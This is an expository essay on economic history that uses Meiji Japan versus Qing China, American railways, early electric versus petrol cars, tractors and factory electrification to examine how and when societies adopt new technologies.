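The economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued that as long as some societies remain creative, the others will eventually have to follow. The shogunate could stop an arms race among the daimyo, but it had no power over gunmakers and shipbuilders in Europe and America, who kept improving their weapons.

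### Rearmament after 1853

In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Edo Bay with a squadron of American warships and demanded that Japan open to foreigners or risk war. The shogunate gave way, and in the treaties that followed it gave up the right to set its own tariffs.

Two powerful domains in the south-west, Satsuma and Chōshū, learned about Western weapons more directly. British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital, Kagoshima, in 1863, after men from Satsuma had attacked a group of British subjects in 1862. In 1864 British, French, Dutch and American ships bombarded Chōshū. By 1866 the shogunate had French instructors training its own troops.

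In the Meiji Restoration of 1868, Satsuma, Chōshū and two other domains overthrew the shogunate and restored the emperor as head of the government. The new rulers began turning the domains into prefectures in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873. They modelled their army on France's and their navy on Britain's. In 1877 the new army defeated a rebellion by 80,000 samurai, members of the old warrior class, many of whom resented losing their stipends and their right to carry swords.

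Rearmament didn't depend much on which side won the civil war. The winners had fought under the slogan "revere the emperor and expel the barbarians", but once in power they copied Western institutions. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2017), in *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence*, point out that the shogunate had begun a similar programme, modernising the navy and approving a first railway. Its 1866–67 plans to centralise power hastened the war, because Satsuma and Chōshū feared they would soon lose their chance to overthrow it.

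Public opposition didn't stop the reforms either. Peasants rose against conscription, the new land tax and compulsory schooling. In some places they believed a rumour that the government was draining people's blood and sending it along the telegraph lines to foreigners. The government put down these revolts by force, though it later lowered the land tax. Japan after 1853 comes close to meeting the strong standard for unavoidable adoption, because both sides in the civil war wanted to rearm and popular resistance didn't prevent it.

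### Why China took longer

China had faced the Western powers earlier than Japan but modernised later and less. The Qing dynasty lost the First Opium War in 1842 and the Second in 1860. From 1861, in the Self-Strengthening Movement, its officials built arsenals, shipyards and military academies but left most of the country's institutions unchanged. Koyama and colleagues quote Mokyr's view that Japan adopted European technology "lock, stock, and barrel" while China tried for decades to import the weapons and keep its old institutions. The Meiji Restoration came 15 years after Perry's arrival in Japan, but the Qing court did not announce similarly broad reforms until 1901, 59 years after its first defeat and six years after losing a war to Japan.

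Similar pressure produced different responses, which is awkward for Dafoe's theory. Koyama and colleagues explain the difference mainly by the two countries' sizes. Their model represents a country as a line with a possible enemy at each end. A government's power weakens with distance from its base, and the cost of that power rises with its square, so doubling the power quadruples the cost.

Before the Opium Wars, China's main threat came from the steppe to the north, and one government based near the northern border could deal with it. Then Western navies arrived on the coast while Russia pressed from inland, so China had to defend two frontiers at once that were far apart. Japan also faced threats on more than one side, but its frontiers were close together.

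In their numerical example, Japan is 2 units long and China is 18, and each unit of length yields 10 in taxable income. Every government costs 10 to run, before any spending on defence. Japan gains by uniting, because two governments would use up its whole income of 20 on running costs, while a single government would have 10 left for defence.

China is in the opposite position. If the threat at each end is 20, the model's formulas imply that one government in the middle would have to spend about 760 on defence, far more than its income of 180. Two governments, each based near one frontier, would need only about 34 apiece. The Qing court gave more power to the provinces but was unwilling to divide the government in two, and it wavered between centralising and decentralising until it fell.

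According to this model, reform is also harder in a large country because a government must be strong enough in every region to overcome local opposition. A united Japan already had this strength, while a divided China would be strong near its frontiers but weak in the interior, and would have to spend more to extend its control. In the example, this extra spending is worthwhile if reform triples income but not if it raises income by half. Officials who disagreed about the benefits could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to reform. China did face local opposition. Its first working railway, 14.5 kilometres long, was dismantled in 1877 amid unrest among the people who lived near it.

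Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, put more weight on the beliefs of rulers and officials. They argue that the longer a state has dominated its neighbours, the more entrenched its old practices become. Its leaders take longer to see that these practices are failing, and its officials are less willing to carry out reforms. Japan had long been weak compared with China, so its leaders and officials quickly accepted the need for change.

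China had been the strongest state in Asia for centuries, and in the 1860s the dominant conservative view was that it could defeat the Europeans if it really wished to. The Empress Dowager Cixi, the most powerful figure at court, blocked railway development until 1889, and in 1898 a conservative coup cut short an attempt at wider reform. Provincial officials also resisted, undoing tax increases with informal reductions. Haym and Motin add that if geography were the main factor, Japan, protected by the sea, should have felt less need to reform than China.

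It's hard to choose between these explanations, because China was both larger than Japan and more used to being dominant. Both papers also apply their arguments to the Ottoman Empire, but it too was large and used to being dominant. A large state with a long history of weakness would be a better test. Haym and Motin risk arguing in a circle, since they say that embeddedness becomes apparent through resistance to reform, which is what embeddedness is supposed to explain. They can avoid this by measuring how long a state had been dominant before the crisis began, as their theory allows.

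Either explanation could be added to Dafoe's theory. Anticipatory selection works only if leaders recognise the danger and can act on it. Otherwise, the remaining mechanism is selection between groups, which is slower and more damaging.

### Adoption or defeat

In Dafoe's theory, a society under pressure either adopts its rivals' technology or loses territory, independence or its government. China handed Hong Kong to Britain, 600,000 square kilometres to Russia, and Taiwan to Japan. Korea, Vietnam and Sulu, a small state in South-East Asia, lost their independence. In the model Koyama and colleagues use, a very small state collapses even under modest threats, whether or not it reforms, so adoption would not save it.

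Both outcomes fit the theory, so it is hard to refute unless someone specifies in advance which outcome to expect and by when. Even without a date, it would count against Dafoe's theory if states that kept weaker weapons and armies did just as well in war as their rivals, or if a century of intense competition left states' military practices no more alike than before.

For a whole system of competing states, it may not matter much whether a given state adopts a technology or is conquered after refusing it. Imagine ten states, nine of which adopt modern guns and then conquer the tenth, which has refused them. All the surviving states now have modern guns, so adoption looks universal, even though one state in ten refused them for as long as it was independent. That state could avoid adopting guns, but only by accepting the consequences of refusing them.

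A government's freedom to refuse a technology depends on how bad the consequences are and how soon they arrive. If refusal means certain conquest within a few years, almost any government will adopt the technology, regardless of who leads it. Many of Japan's leaders after 1853 believed they were close to this position. Refusal is more realistic if the losses come gradually over sixty years, as China's did. Cixi dominated the Chinese court from 1861 until her death in 1908, and the dynasty fell less than four years later.

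The interests of a society and its rulers can also differ. The shogunate's plans for reform helped bring on the war that destroyed it. In China, the provincial assemblies that the court created during its late reforms turned against the dynasty in 1911–12. Reform may have been China's best defence against foreign powers, but it was dangerous for the Qing, so they were not necessarily misjudging their own interests when they were reluctant to reform.

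## Railways and early cars, and the difference a workable alternative makes

A country that refuses a technology loses less if something else can do nearly the same job. Measuring the loss requires estimating what would have happened without the technology, as economists have done for American railways since the 1960s.

In the early 1850s American boats carried six times as much freight as the railways. By 1889 the railways carried five times as much as the boats, and canal owners had abandoned one waterway after another. Many historians concluded that the United States could not have grown as it did without railways. The economist W. W. Rostow thought railways had done more than any other single cause in history to start countries on sustained growth.

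### Fogel and the social saving

The economist Robert Fogel disputed this view in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* (1962) and again in a 1964 book. He argued that the railways' success showed only that they did a similar job for less money, not how much less. Suppose a Chicago merchant makes a profit of 9 cents on a bushel of wheat priced at 90 cents. If railways cut the cost of getting it to market by 2 cents, his profit rises by 22%, so he and every other merchant have a strong reason to stop using boats. Yet saving 2 cents a bushel on all the wheat shipped from the Midwest to the East and South in 1890 comes to only $3.3 million, less than 0.03% of that year's national product.

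Fogel measured the value of railways by their *social saving*, or how much more society would have had to pay to do the same things without them. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) defines it as the old price minus the new price, multiplied by the quantity people buy at the new price. If a town ships 1,000 tons of flour a year by rail at $8 a ton, and a canal would charge $10, the social saving is $2,000 a year.

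This overstates the loss, because the town would ship less if it had only the canal. If it shipped 600 tons, it would pay $1,200 more for them and lose the benefit of shipping the other 400, which is worth about $400 if demand falls steadily as the price rises. The true loss would be about $1,600. Fogel was happy to overstate the loss because he wanted to show that railways were not indispensable, and an estimate that is small despite being too high is good evidence for that.

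The result depends almost entirely on which alternative railways are compared with. Moving a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than a cent by rail. If wagons had been the only alternative, the social saving on farm products would have been more than a third of the national product. But all the main grain and livestock markets of the Midwest were on navigable water, and sending wheat from Chicago to New York cost nearly four times as much per ton-mile by rail as by water. Fogel added an allowance for costs that water rates left out, since boats took longer routes, lost more cargo and could not run for about five months of the year.

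Fogel put the social saving from railways in 1890 at no more than 0.6% of national product for trade in farm products between regions. He put it at 2.1% for trade within regions, where farmers needed to get their crops to the nearest market. Much of this came from farmland more than 40 miles from a waterway, which he treated as worthless without railways. The two figures add up to 2.7%, and a rough extension to all freight, leaving out passengers, raised the total to at most 4.7%. The economic historian Davis sums up the book as concluding that, without railways, Americans would have reached their income level of 1 January 1890 by 31 March of the same year.

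Fogel also asked what Americans would have built instead of railways. He used topographical maps, as a canal engineer would, to plan 37 extra canals with a total length of 5,000 miles. He estimated that they would have prevented 30% of the losses within regions. But he chose the canals himself, and a canal that helps the country may not make money for its owner. Swisher, in *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*, avoids this problem by modelling transport companies that build whichever canals are profitable.

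### Why the social saving might be wrong

Some objections concern Fogel's use of prices. Society gains when costs fall, but he mostly had data on prices, and a lower price can simply move money from the carrier to the customer. He also assumed that boats could have carried the extra traffic at 1890 rates. Congestion might have raised those rates, although bigger boats might have lowered them. Without competition from railways, boat owners might also have charged more.

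The economist Paul David made a more serious objection. Cheap transport lets other industries grow, and some of them become more efficient as they grow. David suggested that the benefits could be ten times the social saving, but he didn't name any industries where this had happened. Leunig gives the example of the mail-order company Sears, whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages. Sears could buy and store goods on a huge scale because railways could carry them quickly to customers all over the country, which canal boats could not have done.

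Fogel's method leaves out this kind of benefit, so his figure is an upper limit only if freight users gain nothing beyond what they save on transport. Whether he was far wrong depends on the size of the other gains, which nobody could measure well for decades.

### Two later estimates

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, used the price of farmland to study the effect of railways. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of American counties by rail, water and wagon. They then used these routes to work out each county's *market access*, which is higher when the county can trade cheaply with many people elsewhere. A new line in Ohio can therefore change the market access of a county in Iowa that has gained no track. A simple comparison of counties with and without railways would miss such effects, and would count business that had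 merely moved between counties as growth.

Donaldson and Hornbeck then compared changes in market access with changes in land values between 1870 and 1890. In the 2013 working-paper version, the value of a county's farmland rose by about 11% when its market access rose by 10%. In the published paper, they estimate that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60%.

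Measured against the whole economy, this loss is close to Fogel's figure. All the country's farmland yielded an annual return worth only 5.35% of national product, and 60% of that is about 3.2%. The main disagreement is over substitutes. By the working paper's estimate, Fogel's canals would have recovered only 13% of the loss, and better country roads about 20%. Railways could run close to far more farms than canals could.

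In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) found much larger losses by measuring some of the gains that David had in mind. Using manufacturing census data, they found that businesses in a typical county spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. In a perfectly competitive economy, businesses would keep expanding until another dollar of spending brought in only a dollar of revenue. These businesses stopped earlier, perhaps because they could not borrow enough or because they made more money by keeping prices high.

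Suppose that cheaper freight leads a factory to spend another $80 and produce another $100 worth of goods. The economy gains $20 that appears neither in the factory's freight bill nor in the price of land. Fogel's method and Donaldson and Hornbeck's method both miss this gain. The railways could produce it without making any factory more efficient, just by encouraging undersized factories to grow.

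In their main estimate, Hornbeck and Rotemberg find that American productivity in 1890 would have been 26.7% lower without railways, equivalent to losing about 12 years of growth. They define productivity as the total value of the economy's output minus the cost of its inputs, so the figure depends partly on the number of people and businesses. Fogel's extra canals would have reduced the loss only to 23.5%. Railways that charged double would have reduced it to 8.7%, so even expensive railways would have been a much better substitute than the extra canals.

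The 26.7% figure assumes that, without railways, people would have left the United States, or never come, until those who remained were as well off as they actually were in 1890. The population would then have been 66% smaller. If it had stayed the same, productivity would have been only 5.5% lower, or about 8% after adding Fogel's 2.7% for the direct cost of transport, but workers' real wages would have fallen by about a third. If the population had been a third smaller, productivity would have been 14% lower.

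The estimate also assumes that farms were held back as much as factories were. If only factories were held back, the main figure falls to 16.5%, which is still several times Fogel's estimate of the loss. His figure of three months now looks much too low, though estimating by how much requires an assumption about how many immigrants would have stayed in Europe.

### How a modest advantage wins every customer

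Whether railways were indispensable to American growth is a different question from whether Americans were certain to adopt them. Even if Fogel was right that railways added little to national income, merchants would still have switched to them to save 2 cents a bushel. Canals were a close substitute, which reduced what the country would have lost without railways, but a merchant who stayed with the canal would have had to accept a smaller profit than his competitors or charge more for his wheat. Adoption was therefore close to unavoidable for individual merchants once a line existed and saved them money.

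The people who paid for the lines had weaker incentives. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the railways gave society a return of 48% a year on the money invested in them, but that the railway companies kept only 7% of this. The companies' return in 1890 was about 3.5%, when mortgages paid around 8%. Investors had made their decisions earlier, when they may have expected more, but they could easily have built too few railways while the country would have gained from more. A technology's great value to society does not make its adoption certain if the people who must pay for it receive little of that value.

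The size of the loss matters a great deal to governments. If a government had banned railways, the country would have given up less than 5% of its income on Fogel's figures, a loss that a determined government could probably have afforded. On Hornbeck and Rotemberg's figures, the country would have had either far fewer people or much poorer workers, which would have been dangerous for a state with strong rivals.

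Having a substitute mainly affects what people can achieve by acting together. A law against railways would have stopped merchants from undercutting one another by rail, and the canals would have limited the harm from the ban. Without such a law, the canals would still have lost their traffic to the railways.

### Three kinds of car

Railways began to replace canals that had been in use for decades, whereas the first American cars competed with other cars that were just as new. According to Longreads, dozens of inventors began showing experimental cars within a few years in the 1890s, which is strong evidence that alternative designs were available. William Morrison drove an electric car through Chicago in 1891, the Duryea brothers ran a petrol car in 1893, and the Stanley brothers produced their first steam car in 1897.

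In 1900 only about 20% of American-made cars ran on petrol. The rest were steam or electric. *The Rise and Fall of Early Electric Cars* (2025), from the engineers' professional association IEEE, explains that the industry expected all three types to survive. Cars were a luxury, and wealthy motorists often owned several kinds for different journeys. Petrol cars were noisy and smelly, and drivers had to start them with a crank. Steam cars took time to warm up. Electric cars had none of these problems and were more reliable, but they could not travel as far on a charge as the others could before refuelling.

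Steam and electricity also had a head start in engineering. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, engineers had been using steam engines in ships and trains for decades and had recently built electric trolley systems.

Petrol cars nevertheless dominated from the 1910s. By then Henry Ford was mass-producing them cheaply, and an electric starter motor had replaced the hand crank. Many motorists also wanted to tour the countryside, and petrol cars were better suited to that.

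### How an early lead can decide the winner

Petrol cars may have won because they were the best cars, or because an early lead helped them win. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled the second possibility, first in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and then in an influential 1989 article. His model applies to technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them, a property economists call *increasing returns to adoption*.

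Petrol cars can become more useful as more people adopt them, because more petrol cars on the road mean more filling stations and mechanics. The same can be true of railways. The survey *Path Dependence* gives the example of track gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more useful to a railway when neighbouring railways use it too.

In the model, two technologies compete for buyers who arrive one at a time, in random order. Suppose half the buyers value technology A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. At first the two have similar numbers of adopters, so buyers follow their own tastes.

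Suppose that, by luck, 71 people have adopted B and only 50 have adopted A. For a buyer who naturally prefers A, A is worth 10 + 5 = 15, while B is worth 8 + 7.1 = 15.1. This buyer chooses B, which increases B's lead, so every later buyer chooses B too. A buyer who prefers A would be indifferent if B led by exactly 20, and would choose B at any larger lead. If more of the early buyers had happened to prefer A, A could have taken the whole market instead.

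In this example one technology always takes over, after an average of 441 buyers. Nobody can tell beforehand which it will be, even if they know exactly what every type of buyer wants. Policy also has to come early, because the subsidy needed to make the next buyer choose A rises from just over 0.1 when B leads by 21 to more than 8 when B leads by 100.

As early as 1890, Alfred Marshall speculated that a market with increasing returns would go to whichever firm "first gets a good start", according to the Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur*. Arthur later showed how chance could decide which firm got that start.

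In this model, a worse technology can take over only if some early buyers have different needs or the better one arrives late. If every buyer preferred A, the first would choose A and so would all the rest. The benefits of having more adopters must also be large enough to outweigh buyers' own preferences. If those benefits stopped growing after 15 adopters, they would never add more than 1.5, and no lead could overcome a difference of 2. Each technology would then keep its own customers, much as the car industry expected in 1900.

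### What an earlier electricity grid might have changed

The economic historians Taalbi and Nielsen looked for evidence of such a process in data on more than 36,000 American passenger car models made between 1895 and 1942. They explain in *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, published in Scientific American, that electric cars cost more, but not after adjusting for performance. By the 1910s the average electric car could go about 90 miles on a charge, partly because it was small and light.

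One explanation for the failure of early electric cars is that drivers had too few places to charge them. Early in the twentieth century, electricity was largely confined to cities, which confined electric carmakers to cities too. Private utilities saw little profit in supplying households, and in the early 1930s most American homes still had poor electricity or none. Large federal loans for rural electrification came only with Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. By then carmakers had long since settled on petrol, and they stayed with it as electricity spread.

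Taalbi and Nielsen used their statistical model to ask what would have happened if the grid had grown at much the same pace but 15 or 20 years earlier. In the model, this was enough to put electric cars ahead, especially in cities. *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021), a summary of the work, reports that electric cars might have reached a market share of 68–79% with the grid 20 years earlier. Taalbi and Nielsen consider a divided system most plausible, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside. The historian David Kirsch had suggested something similar.

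The exact share is less certain than the general result. The data cover the car models that makers offered rather than the number of cars people bought. A grid that arrived twenty years earlier would also have changed other things, such as where people lived and how much electricity cost. Taalbi and Nielsen fitted their statistical model to the actual history, so it may not capture these changes.

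Moving an entire grid by twenty years is also a much larger change than the accidents in Arthur's model. The study gives some support to the idea that an industry can keep to its early choice after conditions change, but little to the idea that the choice was an accident. If Taalbi and Nielsen are right, carmakers had a good reason to favour petrol at the time.

A different policy on electricity might still have been realistic, since an American government could have started subsidising rural power lines before the 1930s without any new invention. It seems less plausible that one would have done so early enough to matter, because the grid would have had to spread while both cars and household electricity were new. Few politicians then would have seen the future of the car as a reason to pay for power lines.

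### Were electric cars simply worse?

The usual reply is that batteries were not good enough. The Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group, points to Henry Ford's attempt to make an electric car with a battery that Thomas Edison was developing. Ford had money, factories and every opportunity to sell such a car, but he and Edison gave up because the battery was too heavy and expensive for a car that had to compete with petrol cars.

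Ford and Edison's attempt at an electric car is good evidence about batteries, but they made it after petrol cars had become cheap. It therefore doesn't show how electric cars would have fared with an earlier grid and more years of large-scale production. Still, charging stations would not have made batteries lighter, and for a driver who wanted to cross the country, petrol was a more convenient store of energy than any battery Edison could offer.

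People on both sides cite Kirsch. In Skift's *Why there were more electric cars on the road in 1900* (2012), he rejects the idea that petrol won because its engine was inherently better. MasterResource, a blog sceptical of electric cars, quotes his book's claim that no electric car since 1902 had been able to "compete effectively" with the petrol cars of its day. These statements are compatible, because missing charging points, badly run companies or a lack of investment can make a car worse in practice even if nothing about its motor made this necessary.

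Kirsch describes the Electric Vehicle Company, which ran electric cabs with batteries that workers could swap. It collapsed in 1912, and he blames poor organisation as much as technology. Swappable batteries would have solved part of the range problem in a city, where a cab is never far from its depot. The company's failure even under those conditions suggests that batteries were not the only difficulty.

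### Liebowitz and Margolis's doubts about lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that markets often get stuck with a worse technology. In the 1990s, they argued that people use the term "path dependence" for several different situations. Early events may have lasting effects that do no harm, as when a country drives on the left. People may also make a sensible choice and regret it later, when they know more. In their view, the market has made a mistake that someone could have corrected only if people could have switched to something better, the benefits would have outweighed the trouble of switching, and people knew this at the time. They thought there were few convincing examples of such mistakes.

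Their main reason is that a correctable mistake is also a chance to make money. If B leads by 30 in the earlier example, but every buyer from now on naturally prefers A, the maker of A can win the next ten customers with discounts that start at just over 1 and shrink as the lead does, for a total of about 5.5. After that, A wins customers without a discount. If there are 1,000 customers still to come, this is a very good investment. With a lead of 100, the discounts would total about 324, which might still be worth paying.

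In Arthur's model, buyers take each technology's current number of users as given, and nobody owns either technology, so nobody promotes one. Real companies can attract buyers by offering low introductory prices, renting out equipment or promising to supply parts. The worse the winning technology is, the more its rivals stand to gain by displacing it, so the largest mistakes should be the easiest to correct.

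The argument is weaker where no single company can collect the reward. Nobody owned the idea of the electric car, and a company that paid to build charging stations would have helped its competitors too. The best-placed group was probably the Electric Vehicle Association of America, which brought together car makers, battery makers and electricity companies. MasterResource quotes Kirsch's account of how the association helped pay for a modest revival of electric vehicles, especially for deliveries. It may have failed to achieve more because the vehicles were not good enough, or because its members could not agree to spend enough.

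At worst, the petrol car looks like a sensible choice that people later had reason to regret. Taalbi and Nielsen estimate that electric cars could have cut carbon dioxide emissions per mile from personal transport by up to 75% in 1940. But American drivers and car makers in 1905 had no reason to count those emissions as a cost, and would have ignored them even with perfect information. The costs an industry counts can therefore decide which version of a technology wins, and governments can use taxes and rules to influence which costs it counts.

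Even so, Americans probably wouldn't have kept to horses. Dozens of inventors were working on cars, and three types already worked, so if one had failed, the others could have taken its place. A government that wanted electric cars in its cities had a realistic chance of getting them, at least if it started early, but to avoid cars altogether it would have had to refuse all three types.

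## Tractors and electric motors, and why better machines took decades to spread

By the 1910s the petrol car had beaten its steam and electric rivals, but the petrol tractor took another forty years to replace the farm horse. In 1920 fewer than 4% of American farms had a tractor, and most did not have one until the early 1950s. Factory owners were about as slow to replace steam engines with electric motors, though no government had banned tractors or electric motors.

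Delays like these are normal. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, a study of the tractor by the economists Manuelli and Seshadri, cites a survey of 265 innovations, most of which took between 15 and 30 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. Many economists blame such delays on ignorance, a lack of credit or resistance from people who stand to lose. People may instead have waited because the new machine wasn't yet worth its cost to them.

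### When a new machine is worth its cost

A user gains by switching to a new machine when its yearly benefit is greater than its full yearly cost. The full cost includes the purchase price spread over the machine's life, interest, repairs, and whatever the user spends on switching. Such a machine has cost-adjusted superiority for that user, but it may not for another.

Suppose a tractor costs 1,500 and lasts ten years. The farmer loses 150 a year to wear and pays about 75 a year in interest. He also spends 750 on new implements and learning to use them, or 75 a year over the ten years. These fixed costs total 300 a year, however much land he works. If the tractor saves him 2 an acre in wages and horse feed, after paying for fuel, he breaks even at 300 ÷ 2 = 150 acres. With 100 acres, he would save only 200 and be 100 a year worse off, even though the tractor ploughs just as well on a smaller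 farm.

The threshold is the fixed yearly cost divided by the saving per acre, so it can fall without any change in the machine. If wages rise and the saving grows to 3 an acre, the threshold drops to 100 acres. A farmer with 120 acres who was right to keep his horses last year would now save money by replacing them with a tractor.

A falling threshold can also explain why adoption often starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again. Imagine 100 farms, of which 10 have more than 200 acres, 20 have 150 to 200, 40 have 100 to 150, 20 have 50 to 100, and 10 have less than 50. As the threshold falls from 200 acres to 150, then 100, then 50, the number of farms that gain from a tractor rises from 10 to 30, 70 and 90. Adoption then follows an S-shaped curve, even if every farmer switches as soon as a tractor pays.

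Waiting can make sense even on a farm above the threshold. If a farmer expects an equally good tractor to cost 200 less next year, buying now will lose him an extra 200 in resale value. He should wait unless he would gain more than that from a year's use. Rapid improvement can therefore slow adoption for a time, because buyers expect it to continue.

### Why hybrid corn spread at different speeds

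*Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957), the classic study of how profit affects the spread of a technology, examines why American farmers adopted hybrid corn much earlier in some areas than in others. Breeders produce hybrid corn seed by crossing inbred lines, and it usually yields more than the ordinary corn it replaced.

For each state, and for smaller districts, he fitted a *logistic curve*, a common formula for S-shaped growth. It gives the share of corn land under hybrid seed in year t as

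share = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

K is the ceiling at which use levels off, b sets how fast use approaches the ceiling, and a sets how early adoption begins. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years. Manuelli and Seshadri calculate from Griliches's estimates that this took 4 to 12 years, depending on the area, so b ranged from about 1.1 in the fastest areas to 0.37 in the slowest.

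Griliches explained the differences mostly by profitability. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for the conditions in each area, and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected to earn most. Once farmers could buy suitable seed, they adopted it faster, and eventually more widely, where it added more to their profits. Farmers in areas that started late may have had no good hybrid to buy, so availability differed between regions of the same country.

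Griliches (1960) later showed that the use of combines, corn pickers, balers and forage harvesters had followed similar curves. The shape alone is weak evidence of the cause, because a fashion can spread along the same curve. Comparing areas gives better evidence, because one can estimate what a farmer would gain from hybrid seed without looking at how many farmers bought it.

### Were farmers slow to buy tractors?

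Economic historians who applied the threshold rule to tractors usually concluded that farmers had been too slow to buy them. Sally Clarke estimated that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but hadn't. Adjusted for inflation, the average tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as it did in the 1940s and 1950s, when farmers bought far more of them.

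Manuelli and Seshadri tried to explain the same history without assuming that farmers made mistakes. In their model, farms can freely rent land, labour, tractors and horses, and always choose the most profitable mix. Using actual prices and wages from 1910 to 1960, Manuelli and Seshadri calculated how many tractors these farms would have used, and the result closely follows the actual number.

Tractors took decades to spread partly because farm wages hardly changed between 1910 and 1930, halved in the early 1930s and doubled only in the 1940s. Horses required more labour than tractors, so higher wages made them more expensive to use. Tractors also got better. By Manuelli and Seshadri's index, the quality of the average new tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while its price rose only modestly.

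They then held one factor at a time at its 1910 level. With wages fixed, the model has about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s. With quality fixed, it has far too few in every decade, especially after 1940. Farmers in the model also respond strongly to costs. When horse power becomes 1% more expensive relative to tractor power, the ratio of tractor work to horse work rises by about 5.5%.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's values to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity so that farm output would match in every year. After 1940, horses also disappear faster in the model than they did in reality. However, the model follows farm employment and land prices fairly well, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.67, even though Manuelli and Seshadri did not design it to explain either.

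This is good evidence that wages and quality alone could have caused the delay. It doesn't prove that every farmer could get a loan or knew what tractors could do. Manuelli and Seshadri suggest that diesel locomotives had a similar history. The first American one appeared in 1924, but railways didn't buy many until the 1940s and 1950s, when the engines were better and wages were higher.

### Horses, farm size and old equipment

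National figures don't show the large differences between regions. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) gives these census figures for the percentage of farms with a tractor. The West North Central states run from North Dakota and Minnesota down to Kansas and Missouri, and the East South Central states are Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi.

| Year | United States | West North Central | East South Central |
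|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 0.5 |
| 1930 | 13.5 | 26.5 | 2.1 |
| 1940 | 23.1 | 44.7 | 3.6 |
| 1950 | 46.9 | 71.8 | 18.8 |
| 1959 | 72.3 | 88.0 | 47.2 |
| 1969 | 80.8 | 88.0 | 70.7 |

A 1920 prediction that most American farms would soon have tractors would have come true by 1945 in the West North Central states, but not until the 1960s in the East South Central states. The date also depends on whether one counts farms or horsepower. Large farms bought tractors first, so in 1940 tractors accounted for about 65% of the horsepower on farms, although only 23% of farms had one.

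Early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing crops. The McCormick-Deering Farmall of 1924 was the first that could do both. Rubber tyres, which Allis-Chalmers began fitting to new models in 1932, made tractors better at hauling. Until these improvements arrived, a farmer with a tractor often needed horses as well, and in 1940 about four-fifths of the farms with a tractor still had horses or mules. Tractors were better than horses for ploughing years before they were better for running a whole farm, so their success at ploughing did not determine when farmers would give up their horses or how many would do so.

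Tractors also made horses cheaper by reducing demand for them. By 1925 a grown horse was worth less than half its 1915 value, after adjusting for inflation. Land that had fed horses could now produce food for people, which pushed down crop prices and therefore the cost of feed. Olmstead and Rhode think these lower prices helped to delay the adoption of tractors in the South. In 1925 only 1.3% of farms in the East South Central states had a tractor, but horse prices had halved in five years, partly because farms and cities elsewhere were getting rid of their animals. Tractor dealers in California shipped the horses they took in part exchange to southern markets.

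Manuelli and Seshadri dispute the importance of horse prices. When they hold these prices at their 1910 level, the number of tractors in their model hardly changes, because buying the horse was a small part of the cost of using one. But this experiment leaves out the fall in feed prices, and a national model might not show a delay that mostly affected one region. For example, cheap horses may have mattered a great deal in Mississippi but very little in Kansas.

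Breeders responded to the tractor long before horses disappeared. Olmstead and Rhode find that breeders produced fewer foals as the price of a grown horse fell relative to the cost of raising one. By the mid-1920s, a generation before horses were gone, they usually made up only 15% to 30% of farmers' investment in new power, and most of the money was going into tractors. Yet animals still provided 60% of the horsepower on farms in 1930. Horses were slow to disappear because they last a long time. If they work for fifteen years and nobody replaces them, about half will still be working after seven or eight years.

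Larger farms were more likely to have tractors, as the threshold rule suggests. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that 10% more cropland per farm raised the odds of having a tractor by about 8%. They also found that having a tractor led farmers to take on more land. In the Dakotas, 44% of early buyers added land, 139 acres on average. Many owners also ploughed for their neighbours for a fee. A farmer with 120 acres and a threshold of 150 could therefore buy a tractor if he rented 30 more acres or did paid work on 30 acres of his neighbours' land.

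Growth in farm size accounts for only about 8% of the rise in the odds of having a tractor between 1920 and 1960. The falling cost of tractors and fuel, relative to wages, accounts for another 22%. Most of the rest appears in the estimates only as a change over time, which would include the effects of better tractors and better information, but the estimates don't separate the two.

Farmers without tractors also came under competitive pressure. Olmstead and Rhode conservatively estimate that the country had 956,000 fewer farms in 1960 than it would have had without tractors. So the share of farms with a tractor probably rose partly because farms that never bought one closed.

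### Electric motors in factories built for steam

Factory owners faced a different difficulty because they had built their factories around the old source of power. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single steam engine powered a factory by turning long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling on every floor. Belts and pulleys carried power from the shafts to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows beneath them. The shafts turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

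American manufacturers probably began to drive machinery with electric motors in 1883. By 1889 motors provided only about a quarter of 1% of the power capacity that drove their machines. Steam provided around 80% at the turn of the century, but electricity had overtaken it by 1920. In 1929 electric motors provided about 78%.

At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and changed nothing else. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. This made sense where a waterfall some distance away could supply cheap electricity, or where a small workshop would otherwise need a small, inefficient steam engine. In a large factory with its own steam engine, electricity usually cost more and did little to improve the work.

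The next arrangement was *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. Workers could then shut down one group while the others kept running. The mechanical engineer H. C. Spaulding recommended group drive and complained that manufacturers did not yet see electricity as a way of distributing power inside a factory, which may explain part of the delay.

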